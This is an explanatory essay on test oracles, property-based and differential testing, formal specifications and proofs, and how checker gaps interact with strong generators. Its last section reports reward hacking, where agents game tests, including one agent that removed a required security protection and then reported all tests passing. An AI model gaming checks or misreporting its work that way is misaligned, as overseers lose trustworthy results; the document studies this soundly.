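Testers can check more of what a particular program does by using relations between its outputs. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. Suppose a program computes the sine of an angle in radians. Few people know the sine of 1, but a textbook gives the identity

$$\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$$

The tester runs the sine program on 1 and on π − 1, which is about 2.14159, and compares the two outputs, allowing for rounding. A correct program returns 0.84147 both times. A program that treats the input as degrees returns 0.01745 and 0.03737, so the tester detects the error.

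A program that always returns 0 passes. A more plausible wrong program uses the parabola

$$\frac{4x(\pi - x)}{\pi^2}$$

which roughly follows the sine curve between 0 and π. Replacing x with π − x just swaps the two factors, so this program passes for every x in that range. For 1 and π − 1 it returns 0.86796 both times, which is wrong by about three percent.

More relations catch more faults. In this table, the parabola program handles negative angles by changing the sign:

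| What the program computes | sin(x) = sin(π − x) | sin(−x) = −sin(x) | sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sine | pass | pass | pass |
| the sine, reading x as degrees | fail | pass | fail |
| always 0 | pass | pass | fail |
| the parabola | pass | pass | fail |
| the sine of 3x | pass | pass | pass |

The last program passes all three tests on every input, even though it wrongly returns 0.14112 for x = 1. Checking one known value is enough to catch the error, because the sine of π/6 is 1/2 and this program returns 1.

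Metamorphic testing is especially useful when the right output is very hard to work out, as it is for a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su ran a program on an input, noted which lines never ran, and deleted some of them. The shortened program should still give the same output on that input. If it doesn't, the compiler probably has a bug. In eleven months they collected 147 confirmed bug reports for GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers, without needing to know what a correct translation looks like.

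### Properties and models

A metamorphic relation is one kind of property, which is a statement that should hold for every valid input. In property-based testing, the tester writes a property and describes the inputs it applies to, and a tool generates inputs to look for a counterexample. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues give the example of checking that a sorting function's output is in ascending order, a check that an empty list passes.

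John Hughes, who helped create QuickCheck, the tool that popularized property-based testing, compared several kinds of property in *How to Specify It!* (2020). His example was the binary search tree, which stores keys and their values, with smaller keys to the left and larger ones to the right so that looking up a key is quick. He wrote eight faulty versions of the code for inserting a key, deleting a key and merging two trees, and tested each against the properties.

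| Kind of property | Example | Average tests needed to expose a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | after an insertion, the keys are still in the right places | missed five of the eight faults |
| Postcondition | after an insertion, looking up the new key returns its value, and other lookups are unchanged | 77 |
| Metamorphic | inserting two different keys in either order gives the same contents | 56 |
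| Model-based | inserting a key into the tree has the same effect as inserting it into an ordinary sorted list | 5.8 |

The five faults that the validity properties missed all leave a well-ordered tree with the wrong contents. In one, inserting a key throws away everything already in the tree, leaving a single key that can't be in the wrong place. Postconditions catch this, but each test looks up only one key, and often the fault hasn't affected that key. The model-based tests found faults faster because they compare the entire contents each time.

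Hughes's model-based properties are a full oracle because they completely specify what the code should do. They are also a second implementation of the same operations, using a sorted list instead of a search tree. Each operation took only about one line to write because the programming language already had functions for sorted lists. A list would be too slow for a large collection, since finding an item can mean going through all the others, but that doesn't matter in a test with a few dozen keys. Most of the difficulty in writing a search tree comes from making it fast, and the checker doesn't need to be fast.

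A model saves no work if it has to be almost as complicated as the program. Hughes warned that such a model takes a lot of work to write and may contain the same bugs as the program. In that case he preferred metamorphic properties, although many more of them are needed. Relating every pair of n operations takes about n² properties, while a model needs only one per operation.

Maaz and colleagues used a language-model agent to infer properties from the code and documentation of more than 100 popular Python packages. The agent tested the properties and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56 percent valid, though only 32 percent were both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. When a model ranked the reports, 86 percent of the top-scoring ones were valid. In a later phase, outside experts spent an average of an hour reviewing each serious bug, so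 the agent saved people work in writing properties but created new work in checking the results.

One fault was in NumPy, a package for numerical computing. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative ones, although the distribution contains only positive numbers. The property that every draw is positive takes one line to write, and anyone who knows the distribution can see that it must hold. To fix the function, Maaz and colleagues had to find a more accurate formula, which was harder than writing the property.

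Another report was wrong. The agent found that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday when set to the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of the difference between the two calendar systems. The code and documentation did not make clear which property was right, so the maintainers had to decide.

### Comparing independent programs

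A test oracle that produces the right output for every input is a program that does the task. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* reports that testers who automated their work used such a reference program to generate expected results. Sorting doesn't need one, because the output is right if it is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. The right output of a compiler or a payroll system usually can't be described so briefly, so a full oracle tends to become a second version of the program.

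How hard it is to check a program's output depends on whether someone has already written a second version of the program. There are many C compilers, for example, so testers can compile the same program with several of them and compare the results, a method called differential testing. If four of the compiled programs print 17 and one prints 18, the compiler that produced the 18 is probably wrong.

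Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues used differential testing in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs for compilers to translate. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

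Csmith's developers could use existing compilers, but generating suitable test programs took a lot of work. The C standard lists 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", such as reading past the end of an array, for which a compiler may produce any result. Two correct compilers can therefore disagree on a program that contains undefined behaviour, and the difference would be mistaken for a fault. Csmith had to avoid all such programs while still producing varied ones, and it grew to about 40,000 lines of code.

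Differential testing misses a fault when every version gives the same wrong output. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program, although an earlier experiment had given reason to expect it.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same requirements. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

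Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake in the same difficult place. For example, they compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer at the limited precision the requirements called for.

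Comparing the versions' outputs would still have revealed most of the failures, because on more than nine tenths of the inputs that caused any version to fail, only one version failed. But the experiment undermined the common calculation that if two programs are each wrong once in a thousand runs, both will be wrong on the same run only once in a million.

Yang and colleagues suggested that the result was different with compilers because most compiler bugs are in steps that work on an internal form of the program, and different compilers use very different internal forms. Knight and Leveson's students all worked from the same requirements and found the same parts hard. A second version is therefore most useful as a check when it solves the problem in a different way, as Hughes's lists did for trees.

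These examples only partly support the critics. Writing a second C compiler to test the first would mean doing the task twice. But a few lines of deletion rules exposed bugs in compilers with millions of lines of code, and a check for crashes works on programs its author has never seen. These partial checkers take far less work to write than the programs they test, but each misses many possible faults.

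### Expected outputs written by language models

Most programmers test a program by choosing a few inputs and writing down the output each should give, rather than by writing properties or a second version. Language models can now do this from a plain description, before anyone has written the program. They have to choose inputs on which a faulty program would fail, then work out the correct outputs. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad et al., 2025) found a trade-off between the two. The inputs that reveal errors tend to be the ones whose outputs a model has trouble predicting.

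Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, measured how large this problem is. They used 704 programming problems and kept 142 for evaluation. Each problem came with five to eight programs believed correct and five to 19 faulty ones. A model received only the problem's description, without examples, and wrote five tests in one response. It could not run any code. An expected output counted as correct if it matched the output agreed on by the programs believed correct.

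Suppose a model writes a test for an input whose correct output is 5, and a faulty program prints 4. The input can expose the fault, but the test works only if the model wrote 5 as the expected output. If it wrote 6, the test would reject the faulty program and every correct one too, so Liang and colleagues gave no credit for it. They counted the faulty programs that the model's inputs could have exposed if paired with correct outputs, and separately counted those that its correct tests exposed.

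Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Liang and colleagues also trained versions of it by reinforcement learning. One reward was mainly for valid inputs and correct outputs, and another added credit for exposing faulty programs. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Correct expected outputs | Faulty programs the inputs could expose | Faulty programs the tests exposed |
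|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 28.6 | 24.1 | 12.2 |
| trained for correctness | 47.0 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| trained for correctness and exposing faults | 40.7 | 24.4 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.7 | 32.9 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, through a third-party service | 76.2 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

Before training, the small model missed about half of its chances to expose a faulty program because it got the expected output wrong. Training for correctness raised the share of correct outputs by 18 percentage points, but the share of faulty programs the tests exposed rose by only two points. The model had improved its score partly by choosing easier inputs.

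Liang and colleagues confirmed this by having the trained models swap inputs on 64 problems. The model trained for correctness got 62.7 percent of outputs right on the inputs it had chosen, and 56.2 percent on those chosen by the model also trained to expose faults. Over three training runs, the model trained on both goals found 27 inputs that could expose more than half of a problem's faulty programs, but it wrote the correct output for only three of them.

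GPT-5.6-sol did much better. It gave the right output for 23 of its 24 most revealing inputs and lost only about four percent of its chances to expose faulty programs. A sufficiently capable model can therefore largely overcome the difficulty.

The instructions required every model to solve each input itself, so writing these tests included doing the task on five examples. Solving a few examples can still be much easier than writing the program. A tester can choose a list of three numbers and sort it by hand, while the program has to sort every list. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the models could solve the same problems, so the study can't show whether writing the tests or solving the problems was harder for them.

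Five correct examples are also much weaker than a full oracle. Even if the expected output had been correct for every input GPT-5.6-sol chose, its tests would have missed about 60 percent of the faulty programs.

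## Writing specifications compared with writing programs and proofs

Unlike a set of five worked examples, a formal proof can cover every input, but a proof tool needs a formal specification to check the program against. John Wentworth gives the example of a customer who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor and wants to know whether it does the job and has no security holes. Formal verification could in principle settle both questions, but Wentworth argues that in practice, expressing the requirements formally takes at least as much work as writing the code. He considers this the main reason almost nobody uses such methods.

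### Whether a detailed specification is code

Programmers make a similar point when they say that a sufficiently detailed specification is code. Gabriella Gonzalez defends this saying on the blog Haskell for all, using the example of Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns work to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification of Symphony and invited people to have an AI agent build the program from it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that much of the document was effectively code. It lists the fields of data records, spells out whole procedures in pseudocode, and gives a formula for the wait before retrying a failed task. The wait starts at ten seconds and doubles each time, up to five minutes.

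The document is about one sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program. Gonzalez had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build Symphony from the document in Haskell, but the result had several bugs. Even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. Gonzalez concludes that a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to become code or something very like it. One failed build is weak evidence for that, since a more capable agent might have succeeded with the same document.

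Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal specification, objects in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs, and a piece of code is one of those programs. For example, a customer might ask for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. The request leaves open the programming language, the tool's appearance, and whether a mile counts as 1.6 or 1.609 kilometres. If the customer would be happy with any reasonable choice, the request was detailed enough.

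How long a specification has to be therefore depends on how many of the open choices matter to the person who wants the program. Symphony's document fixes the retry delay to the millisecond, though many users would presumably accept any delay that grows after each failure. Wayne agrees with the saying on one point, which is that writing specifications in a formal language is still work for programmers, and attempts to get business people to do it have failed.

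### Theorems

In mathematics, a statement can be far easier to write than its proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The formal statement, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces, is a single short formula. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

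$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

Lean catches mistakes in the proof, but it doesn't check whether this formula is the one mathematicians meant. Without the second condition, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. An unwanted extra condition could do more harm. If it limited the imaginary part of s to between zero and a trillion, for example, Lean would accept a proof of something mathematicians had already confirmed by computation.

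In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof, the people who develop Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the result. They had made four checks:

1. The statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Alpöge's library compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
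3. The library proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent programs compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, some of them contributed by third parties and written in other programming languages, accepted it.

Only the first check concerned faithfulness. The third guarded against a proof of a different statement under the same name, which could happen if a library contained its own altered definition of the zeta function. Computers did most of the work in the last three checks. Sutherland records that one proof checker took three minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine.

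Nobody had to write the statement in November, and it is short because volunteers have been building up Mathlib's definitions since 2017. To state the hypothesis from scratch, someone would have to define complex numbers, limits, infinite sums and the zeta function itself. Sutherland published a file containing the statements of Alpöge's five main theorems, without their proofs, and the parts of Mathlib those statements need. It has 51,692 definitions and other declarations and takes up 351 megabytes. The full proof has 1,468,418 declarations and takes up 61.6 gigabytes, about 175 times as much. Even with all the groundwork included, the statement is much smaller than the proof, and most of that groundwork also serves other theorems.

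Fermat's Last Theorem needs less groundwork because stating it takes only arithmetic. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents began work on a Lean proof and completed it in eleven days. Anthropic reports that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. The agents also wrote the statements of those theorems. A badly chosen statement could waste their time, but it couldn't make Lean accept a false conclusion.

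These examples show that a faithful checker can take less work to write than a solution. But they are favourable cases. Conjectures become famous partly because people can state them briefly, and mathematicians already agree on what the terms mean. The checks also test only whether the theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard, who has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof. If the goal was to understand why a theorem holds, a proof that nobody has explained doesn't achieve it, and Lean cannot check whether a proof provides that understanding.

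### Short programs

Most software has no agreed formal specification that can be taken from a library. For *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) assembled formal specifications for 1,006 problems from the programming-competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each specification has a precondition, which defines what inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. Each problem also comes with a plain-language description, a correct program written in Rust, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A tool called Verus checks the proofs.

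Xie and colleagues tested ten language models on each job separately. For the first two jobs, a model received the description and wrote either a program or a specification. For the third, it received a correct program and specification and wrote the proof. In a final test it received only the description and had to write all three. This table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models got right in one attempt:

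| Model | Program | Specification | Proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51 | 57.16 | 13.82 | 6.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43 | 27.24 | 12.52 | 3.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14 | 22.56 | 12.92 | 3.68 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.50 | 0.40 | 4.57 | 0.20 |

All ten models did worse on specifications than on programs, as Wentworth would expect. Eight of the ten did worse still on proofs.

The problem LeetCode 34 shows how easily a specification can go wrong. The program receives a sorted list and a target number, and must return the positions of the first and last copies of the target, counting from zero. If the target isn't in the list, it must return −1 twice. For the list 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 10 and the target 8, the right answer is (3, 4). The original postcondition also accepted (−9, −8):

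| Condition | (3, 4) | (−9, −8) |
|---|---|---|
| The output has two numbers | holds | holds |
| If the target is missing, both numbers are −1 | does not apply | does not apply |
| If the first number is −1, the target is missing | does not apply | does not apply |
| If the first number is 0 or more, it is the position of the first copy | holds | does not apply |
| If the second number is 0 or more, it is the position of the last copy | holds | does not apply |
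| Either both numbers are −1 or neither is | holds | holds |
| Added later: each number is −1, or is 0 or more | holds | fails |

The original conditions covered −1 and numbers from 0 up, but not those below −1. A program could return (−9, −8) whenever the list contained the target, and Verus would accept a proof that it was correct. The program would still have to check whether the target was in the list, but not find where. People know that a position can't be −9, which may be why nobody thought to state this in the conditions.

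A coding agent had drafted most of the specifications, and at least two experts had reviewed each one. Xie and colleagues then converted 854 of the postconditions into runnable programs and tested them on incorrect outputs, and 60 accepted at least one. Manual review found that 13 of the other 152, which the tool couldn't convert, were also too permissive. In total, 132 of the 1,006 specifications needed correcting, including those with faulty preconditions and those with errors that the first reviewers had caught.

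### Programs proved against weak specifications

When a model writes the program, the specification and the proof, a weak specification makes the other two easier. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program for LeetCode 34, but its postcondition required only that the output contain two numbers. Verus accepted the proof, but it would also have accepted one for a program that always returned (0, 0). GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same problem, but its proof failed, so a score that counted only successful proofs would favor Claude's answer.

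In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They gave four language models 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model wrote a specification and then a program to meet it. On average, 71.0 percent of the programs passed verification. Of all the programs, only 44.1 percent both passed and had a specification that covered every requirement on a list the researchers wrote by hand. The gap was widest in C, where programs handle computer memory directly and a specification has to define which parts of it a program may change. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 100 C programs, 73 passed, but only 30 of those had a specification that covered every requirement.

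Qian and colleagues then replaced the models' specifications with ones written by people. The share of Claude Sonnet 5's programs that passed rose from 84.5 percent to 94 percent across the four languages. For Qwen3.6-plus in C, the number rose from 50 to 86 out of 100. Qian and colleagues caution that the difference doesn't directly measure errors in the models' own specifications, because a prepared specification gives the model extra information and changes what it has to prove. In Rust, for example, Kimi-K2.7-Code passed on 91 problems with either kind of specification, although only 57 of its attempts with its own specifications also covered all the requirements.

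Better specifications can also make verification harder. Qian and colleagues had the models list the requirements before formalising them, which in every case raised the average share of requirements covered. Kimi's coverage in Rust rose from 70 to 76 percent, but the number of programs that passed fell from 91 to 60. Training a model only on whether its proofs succeed would therefore tend to favour specifications that require little.

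### What the scores measure

GPT-5.5 scored 57 percent on VeriContest's specifications, compared with 98 percent on programs. The gap could mean that specifications are harder to work out, that the model doesn't know the specification language well, or that specifications are graded more strictly.

Much of the gap comes from syntax errors, which caused 72.3 percent of GPT-5.5's failures on specifications. Of its specifications that Verus could parse, about 83 percent were correct, and only about 5 percent had a wrong postcondition. The problems on which GPT-5.5 made syntax errors may have been harder in other ways too, so fixing the syntax wouldn't necessarily raise its score to 83 percent. Other models had more trouble with the content. For example, only about 42 percent of the Claude Opus 4.7 specifications that Verus could parse were correct.

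Models have seen far more ordinary code than Verus specifications. LeetCode and Codeforces problems and many of their solutions are public. Xie and colleagues searched a large collection of public Rust code for sequences of ten symbols from their programs and specifications. On average, 28.1 percent of the sequences in the programs also appeared in the collection, compared with 6.1 percent of those in the specifications.

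The models also had trouble reading specifications. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 97.51 percent of the plain-language descriptions but only 77.44 percent of the formal specifications. This gap counts against the view that a detailed specification is already code, since turning one into a program should then have been easy. Many failures were again syntax errors, such as using number types that exist only in specifications. Others came from following the specification too literally. A condition such as "no pair of items has a larger sum" is clear as a requirement, but a program that checks every pair may be too slow.

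The grading was also stricter for specifications. A program had to pass about 246 tests on average. A specification had to accept the correct outputs in those tests, reject about 2,255 incorrect ones on average, and have a precondition that exactly matched the reference. A precondition that omitted the limits on the size of the numbers would count as wrong, although any program that met such a specification would also work within the limits. Mismatched preconditions alone caused 19.3 percent of GPT-5.5's failures.

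A grader can also reject a good specification. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes COINS, a test built from 164 short programming problems. A model received a description and a correct Python program, and wrote a specification for the proof tool Rocq. A second model then tried to prove that the specification accepted each correct pair of inputs and outputs, of which there were 756 per problem on average. It also tried to prove that the specification accepted each of ten incorrect pairs. A specification counted as good if the prover succeeded on every correct pair and on no incorrect pair. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 28.05 percent.

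A proof can fail because the specification rejects a correct output or because the prover isn't good enough. To estimate how often the prover was the problem, Yang and colleagues tested six provers on specifications that experts had written and reviewed. The best prover, also Gemini 3 Pro Preview, confirmed only 30.49 percent of them. Gemini's own specifications therefore scored almost as well as the experts', and most of the 72 percent that weren't confirmed may be due to the prover. The large number of tests makes such failures more likely. A prover that succeeded 99.8 percent of the time on each of 756 independent tests would fail at least once on 78 percent of correct specifications.

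Some of the errors were real. One problem asks for the first of the longest strings in a list, and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a condition that no copy of the answer may come after any string of the same length. In the list "a", "a", the answer "a" appears at positions 0 and 1, so the condition requires 1 ≤ 0 and the specification rejects the only correct answer.

### Length and effort

The lengths of specifications and programs give some support to the saying that a detailed specification is code. In VeriContest a typical specification is nearly 80 percent as long as the program. The next table also includes seL4, a formally verified kernel, which is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. The figures for VeriContest are medians:

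| | Specification | Program | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest problem | 26 lines | 33 lines | 94 lines |
| seL4 | about 4,900 lines | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines |

The seL4 specification is a little over half as long as the C code. The proof covers 7,500 lines of that code and has about 27 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about three for a typical VeriContest problem. It leaves out the code that starts the system and, according to *seL4*, assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

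Line counts are only a rough guide to effort, because a line of specification may take longer to work out than a line of code. Experts spent several person-weeks writing the 164 specifications in COINS. If that means four weeks of 40 hours, each specification took about an hour. An experienced programmer could probably write one of these short functions in less time, so Wentworth seems to be right for tasks of this size.

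For seL4, by contrast, the specification took much less work than the program. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years. The main specification took about four person-months, while designing and programming the kernel took a little over two person-years. Most of the rest went into the proof and the tools for it. These figures somewhat understate the work of specifying the kernel, because the designers worked out much of its behaviour while programming a prototype, and that time counts as programming. But a specification, like Hughes's sorted lists, can leave out much of what makes the program hard to write, such as speed and memory management.

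Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. On a sample of 200 VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5 used Verus's error messages to correct its proofs, and its success rate rose from 14.5 percent after one round of corrections to 48.5 percent after ten. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI model with no special training in proofs translated the compression library zlib into Lean, then proved the translation correct for every input. In a project like seL4, automating the proof would remove most of the labour, and the specification would make up a larger share of what remained.

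An obvious requirement for a compression program is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. This takes one line to write, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it, so the specification must also cover size. No lossless program can make every possible file smaller, so whoever writes the specification has to decide which files should shrink and by how much. That takes more thought than writing the first requirement.

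### Checking the specification

Someone also has to check the specification, and if they check it against a second specification, that one needs checking too. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Either reading can have a precise specification and a program that provably meets it, so a proof tool would accept both programs even though one of them does not do what the user meant.

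Most of the methods Lahiri surveys reduce how much the user has to judge. One tests the specification on examples before anyone writes the program. The specification must accept the correct outputs and should reject deliberately altered ones. Xie and colleagues found the fault in LeetCode 34 this way.

Lahiri applies the method to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification says that every element of the result must appear in both lists, and that the result must contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it accepts an empty result for any two lists. Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so that the correct result is 2, 3:

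| Altered result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accepts | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | rejects | rejects |

The corrected version requires an element to appear in the result if and only if it appears in both lists. The share of altered outputs that a specification rejects measures how complete it is, and here that share rises from one half to one. Both versions also accept 3, 2. This is a mistake only if the user cares about the order, and a test can't settle that until the user has said whether they do.

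The method needs correct outputs to start from, so the test oracle problem arises again. It also catches only the faults that the alterations expose. If nobody had thought to try negative numbers other than −1, the fault in LeetCode 34 would have gone unnoticed. Lahiri describes tools that use symbolic reasoning to evaluate specifications with conditions such as "for every" or "there is", which a computer can't run directly.

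Incomplete specifications can still be useful. In one of the studies Lahiri cites, language models wrote postconditions for large Java projects with hundreds of known bugs, and these caught about one bug in eight. 3DGen, a system at the other extreme, uses AI agents to turn the written standards for network data formats into a special-purpose specification language. A compiler then translates each specification into C or Rust code that provably meets it. 3DGen has produced code for 20 formats. The saying is literally true here, because the specification is the program's source code. Writing the specification still saves labour, though, since nobody has to write the lower-level code or prove it safe.

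Another system, TiCoder, shows the user examples to accept or reject. A language model writes several candidate programs for the same request, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which they disagree. Suppose the request is to find the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might show the user the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. A user who rejects that output rules out every candidate that keeps duplicates, without writing or reading a formal rule. If the candidates reflect 16 readings of the request, and each answer rules out half of those that remain, four answers leave one. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder.

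Like differential testing, TiCoder can't reveal a misreading that all the candidates share.

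## How faithful a checker must be when a strong generator searches against it

A gap in a specification does harm only when someone proposes a wrong candidate that passes because of it. How faithful a checker must be therefore depends on how many candidates are right and where the wrong ones come from.

### How many accepted candidates are right

Suppose a checker passes every right candidate and 1 percent of the wrong ones. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are right, it accepts those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about half of what it accepts is right. If the task is so hard that only one candidate in 10,000 is right, the same checker accepts that one along with about 100 wrong ones:

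| Candidates that are right | Right ones accepted, out of 10,000 | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 1% |

In general, if a share p of the candidates is right, and the checker accepts a share t of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted candidates that are right is

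$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose nine in ten accepted candidates must be right. If half of all candidates are right, a checker that accepts every right one can also accept one in nine of the wrong ones. If 1 percent are right, it can accept only about one in 890 of the wrong ones, and if 0.01 percent are right, about one in 90,000.

Trying more candidates doesn't improve the ratio of right to wrong answers among those the checker accepts, because both accumulate in the same proportion. If the generator can't do the task at all, every accepted answer is wrong. If the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers and the attempts are independent, there is a 99 percent chance that it will accept at least one of 500 wrong answers.

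By this arithmetic, a better generator can work with a less faithful checker, because more of its candidates are right. That favours the optimists, as long as f stays the same.

### Candidates chosen because they pass

The false acceptance rate depends on both the checker and the mix of mistakes, and a search can change that mix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two older systems that repaired software by trying many patches (changes to the code) until one passed the tests. Wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the systems consider a wider range of patches could reduce the number of correct repairs, because they stopped at an early patch that passed, and that patch was now more likely to be wrong.

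Training can have a stronger effect. Suppose an AI agent makes an honest attempt 999 times in 1,000 and succeeds in a fifth of those, and the checker catches every honest mistake. In the remaining attempt the agent exploits a gap in the checker, which always passes although the result is wrong. Suppose also that each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. The gap then takes over within a few rounds:

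| Rounds of training | Attempts that exploit the gap | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are right | Wrong attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 11% | 29% | 18% | 14% |
| 5 | 76% | 81% | 5% | 80% |

The checker is unchanged, but its false acceptance rate has risen from about 0.1 percent to 80 percent. Anyone who looks only at the pass rate would think the agent had improved fourfold, when it has become four times worse.

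Real training also makes honest attempts more successful, which slows the exploit's spread. If honest attempts succeeded four times in five, the exploit would need about 31 rounds to make up half of all attempts, compared with between four and five rounds in the example. The exploit therefore spreads fastest on tasks that are hard for the agent, and the first calculation showed that these tasks also need a more faithful checker.

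*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. It is a kind of false acceptance in which the agent exploits a weakness in the checker, for example by copying a published answer or interfering with the grading, whereas ordinary false acceptances happen because a test misses an honest mistake. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever passes.

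One way to measure reward hacking is to give agents tasks they cannot pass honestly. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark described in *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), changes the tests for a programming task so that they contradict its description. An agent can then pass only by violating the description, and the right response is to report the contradiction. Agents commonly cheated instead. *SpecGuard* gives a cheating rate of 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench tasks altered this way. In one case, an agent removed a security protection that the description explicitly required, then reported that all the tests passed.

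### Tests that reject good patches

SWE-bench gives agents descriptions of real software problems and takes its hidden tests from the change that originally fixed each problem. The people who wrote the tests wanted to confirm that fix and had no reason to consider others that might work. Developers screened the tests, and the 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults remained after screening. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that reject correct solutions.

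In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for such tests across the whole benchmark. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged as too strict if both predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks of known quality, this method flagged 89 percent of the bad ones and 4 percent of the good ones. It flagged 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified. In one flagged task, a date selector crashes when it receives an enormous year. Any fix that stops the crash satisfies the description, but the test requires the program to return exactly "0-0-0".

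The 30 best agents solved 31 percent of the flagged tasks on average and 88 percent of the others. To find out whether the tests had rejected good patches, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions didn't support. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, 61 percent then passed.

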